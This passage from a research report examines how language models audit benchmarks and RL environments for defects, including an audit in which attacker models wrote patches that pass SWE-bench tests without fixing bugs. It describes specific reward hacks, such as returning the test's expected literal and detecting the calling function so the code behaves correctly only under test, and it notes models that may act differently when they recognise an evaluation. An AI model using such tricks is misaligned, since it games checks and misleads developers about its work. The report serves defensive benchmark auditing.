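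The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to find a real defect as a planted one. If the planted defects were easier to find and the model finds only 40% of the real ones, the library contains about 20 real defects and 12 remain. We could not tell this from the counts of 16 and 8. If the planted defects were harder to find, the estimate is too high.

Differences between types of defect can cause the same error. Suppose the planted defects are 10 flipped signs, all of which the model finds, and 10 stale observations, of which it finds 6. If 2 of the 8 real defects it finds are flipped signs and 6 are stale observations, the estimated total should be 2 / 1 + 6 / 0.6 = 12 rather than 10. Estimating each type separately avoids this problem but requires more planted defects. Even when all types are pooled, finding 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 58% to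 92%, and that uncertainty alone puts the number of real defects between 9 and 14.

The 8 real defects must also be real. If 2 of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 10 to 7.5.

### What can distort a score on planted defects?

A model may notice the edit rather than the defect. Automatic operators can leave code that few programmers would write, such as `reward -= -1`, and the injector in *BuggyMLE* often left a comment justifying its edit. One check is to make harmless edits with the same process. If a model flags 10% of untouched files but 50% of harmlessly edited ones, it is reacting to signs of editing. A second check is to remove comments from both versions of each file, apply the same automatic formatter and rename variables consistently. If the detection rate then falls, the model was relying on surface clues, though some of the fall may come from losing informative names.

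Remembering a well-known environment can also help a model, though the effect is hard to isolate. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, the attacking model was supposed to write wrong solutions, but when it saw no part of the correct solution, 28 of its 91 passing attempts were the correct solution. The model may have memorised these solutions, or the correct solution may have been the shortest way to pass.

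An experimenter can test whether a model relies on memory of an environment by changing the original code and its specification together. Taxi, for example, normally penalizes the agent 1 point per step. If both the code and the specification set the penalty to 2, the code is correct, and a model that flags the number is probably relying on its memory of the original. Testing the same mutation operators on newly written environments of similar length and difficulty would show how much the detection rate depends on familiarity.

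If the model that planted the defects is related to the reviewing model, the reviewer may detect them more easily because they follow familiar patterns, or miss them because both models tend to overlook the same kinds of defects. Having two model families each plant defects and review both sets would reveal either effect.

| Detection rate | Family A's defects | Family B's defects |
|---|---|---|
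| Reviewer from family A | 80% | 65% |
| Reviewer from family B | 70% | 75% |

On average, the reviewers find 77.5% of their own family's defects and 67.5% of the other family's, a 10-point advantage. This gap cannot be explained by one reviewer being more skilled overall or one set of defects being harder, because either would affect both averages equally. A set of defects from fixed operators would provide a further comparison.

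Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and read the code more carefully than it otherwise would. A short, tidy file with a specification and a question about defects looks little like ordinary work. An experimenter can put the same mutants and reference versions into a routine job, such as reviewing a change that adds a logging option, and compare the results. A lower d-prime in the routine job would mean that the model separates defective code from clean code less well outside the test. The model's written reasoning may also mention that the task looks like an evaluation, but the absence of such a mention is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

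### Graders that nobody sabotaged

When tests decide a coding agent's reward, weak tests are reward defects that researchers can look for without planting anything. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in Python projects. The tests check software patches, so they still differ from the reward, observation and termination code of a simulated environment.

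An attacking model was given each bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the promising ones. Claude Sonnet 4 got 25 patches through the tests, on 14 tasks, but on three of those tasks it had reproduced the correct fix. For the other 11 tasks, another model wrote a script that ran the patch and the correct fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs. On all 11, which are 22.4% of all those tested, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the correct fix. One patch returned the literal value that the test expected. Another checked which function had called it and behaved correctly only inside the tests.

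The rate depended heavily on the attacker and on what counted as a difference.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where it differs on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without any of the correct fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

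The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on inputs the report never mentions may be a valid alternative. Every row used the same tests, and only the attacker or what it saw changed. Even Sonnet 5.5, when shown part of the fix, succeeded on only 28 or 29 tasks in any single run, although it succeeded on 35 different tasks across three runs.

Rajan also checked whether 134 publicly submitted systems did unusually well on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run. They solved these tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of the gap arose because the exploited tasks had tests that a model could pass at all, honestly or not. When Rajan combined all three runs and compared exploited tasks only with other tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, a modest excess remained (p = 0.014). High scores on suspect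 tasks therefore can't validate an audit by themselves.

Some of the wrong patches had already been used for training. SWE-smith, a public collection of tasks with injected bugs, includes thousands of agents' solutions that passed the tests and were later used to train another model. Rajan checked 873 of these solutions. He found that 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on an input from the task's bug report, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong. In R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real changes to software, the figures were 16.7% and 5.4%.

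Planting also makes it easier to decide whether a reported problem is a defect, because an injected bug has a small and definite repair, while a real change often has many valid versions. In this comparison, 59% of the solutions in R2E-Gym differed from the reference only on inputs that the bug report didn't describe, compared with 41% in SWE-smith.

### Why reports need to be run

Rajan next had a language model write tests to reject the wrong patches. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the correct fix, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected it. The errors in these tests included a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. A team that added such tests without first running them on the correct fix would have penalised correct solutions.

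A model acting as judge did not reliably catch these errors. It had to decide whether a new test would block a wrong patch, that is, pass on the correct fix and fail on the wrong patch. Across four versions of the procedure, the judge gave 92 positive verdicts. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of these, and 30 were wrong: 14 tests failed on the correct fix, and 16 passed on both patches. When the procedure relied on the judge alone, it reported 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

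Running everything also exposed two defects in Rajan's own code, neither of which raised an error. One program looked up patches by their position in a results file. A later run had overwritten that file, so 19 of the 20 patch texts the program used were not the ones Rajan had verified. Another program applied only the parts of a patch that fit and ran the tests anyway.

For environment code, a reviewing model should therefore back each report with a runnable test, and the experimenter should discard the report if the test doesn't show the predicted discrepancy. Such checks need not cost much, since the attacks by Sonnet 5.5 and the comparison scripts for SWE-bench cost about $14 in model fees.

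Running the code shows its behavior, but someone still has to decide whether that behavior is correct. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the official fix did. Current models also misjudge requirements. In *VADE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra reviewed professional questions and their scoring rules, and human reviewers rejected Fable's flags on nine tasks and Astra's on seven. In most of these false alarms, the model had treated equivalent wording, or an ordinary precision or format requirement, as unfair. In others, it had overlooked a limit stated in the question. Running tests would not settle such disputes, so an expert has to compare the report with the specification.

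Deliberate errors can also help find real defects in a grader. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results rather than software patches. For 40 of its tasks, Rajan damaged the reference outputs in known ways, such as by scaling numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward when the positions in the table were missing.

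One-shot attacks had found none of these five faults. A more persistent attacking agent that had up to an hour per attempt also failed on the four of these tasks that it finished. An attacker looks for a shortcut to the reward, whereas systematic damage can reveal a field that the grader never reads. Liu and colleagues use paired transcripts to apply the same idea to a reward function.

### Other audits of published benchmarks

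Other teams have had language models read whole benchmark tasks and report any problems. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which gives a model the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings together and asks it to find contradictions. In one case, the instructions required chemical formulas in a text notation, while the grader checked for drug names. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presented Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses an agent that can also inspect files and run commands. It reported major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks.

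*AgentSuite* presents COBA, which combines fixed rules with model review to find mismatches between a task's request, tools, expected answer and scoring. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They used automatic checks and a model judge, and found defects in 28 tasks. After they repaired these defects, agents' scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed.

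The audits differ in how they confirmed their reports and in whether they could count misses.

| Audit | Evidence that reports were correct | Evidence about misses |
|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench | The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects | None independent, because the audit itself produced the list |
| BenchGuard on BIXBench | Comparison with corrections by experts | Best model found 13 of 24 known issues; five models together found 20 |
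| Auto Benchmark Audit | Manual review: 73% of 56 major findings fully correct, 91% at least partly | Found 14 of 21 issues that Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers fixed independently |
| COBA | Close agreement with expert reviewers | Agreement cannot reveal defects that the experts also missed |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Automatic checks and a model judge | A later audit found wrong solutions that still passed |

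BenchGuard's results on BIXBench show why a list of known issues is a poor standard for measuring precision. Only 39% of Claude Opus 4.6's findings on the corrected tasks exactly matched an expert correction, but some of the others were plausible defects that the experts had overlooked. In one task, all five models noticed that the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, which the experts had missed. Tu and colleagues therefore call their figure a rate of agreement with people, "not true precision".

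The same lists give only a rough estimate of how often models miss issues. Auto Benchmark Audit found 14 of 21, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 45% to 83%. The version tested could read records of agents' attempts, so the result doesn't apply to review of the task files alone. Somebody had also already noticed all 21 issues. Issues that the maintainers missed may be harder for models to find too, in which case the detection rate over all defects would be lower.

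A careful audit can still miss many defects, as Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows. In an earlier check, Claude Opus 4.5 rated how well each task's tests covered its instructions and gave 15 tasks a low score. The person who ran the check judged two of these to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to assess three others, so 10 of the 12 reports that were decided were right. Precision was good, but the check missed at least 13 of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues later found defective. It looked only at test coverage, so it could not be expected to find every kind of defect. Rajan later found that the original tests for two tasks accepted four wrong solutions in total, and the repaired version of the benchmark had not fixed the fault in either task.

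A benchmark can still accept wrong solutions after extensive human repair. According to Rajan, the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours on a new version and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found a wrong solution that was accepted in 23 of 100 tasks from the new version.

### Why each method measures a different error well

An audit of natural code can measure precision directly. Reviewers need to examine only the flagged files and check each report. The share of reports they confirm is the model's precision on that kind of code, at the rate at which defects actually occur there.

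Counting misses means searching the files that the model passed, which are mostly clean. In the earlier example of 1,000 files with a 5% base rate, the model flags 135 files and passes 865, of which 10 contain a defect. Someone who checks 100 of the passed files at random has about a 29% chance of finding no misses. If they find none, the true share of passed files with a defect could still be as high as 3%, or about 26 files. Since the model found 40 defects, its detection rate could then be anywhere from roughly 60% to 100%. The search also works only if the checkers can recognise defects that both the programmer and the model overlooked.

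The experimenter knows how many defects were planted and where, so they can identify every miss. Precision is harder to carry over to real code, because adjusting it to a realistic base rate works only if the false alarm rate also carries over. It may not, since newly written reference versions are usually tidier than a library that many people have edited for years. Old compatibility code, undocumented conventions and checks in distant files can lead a model to report defects where there are none.
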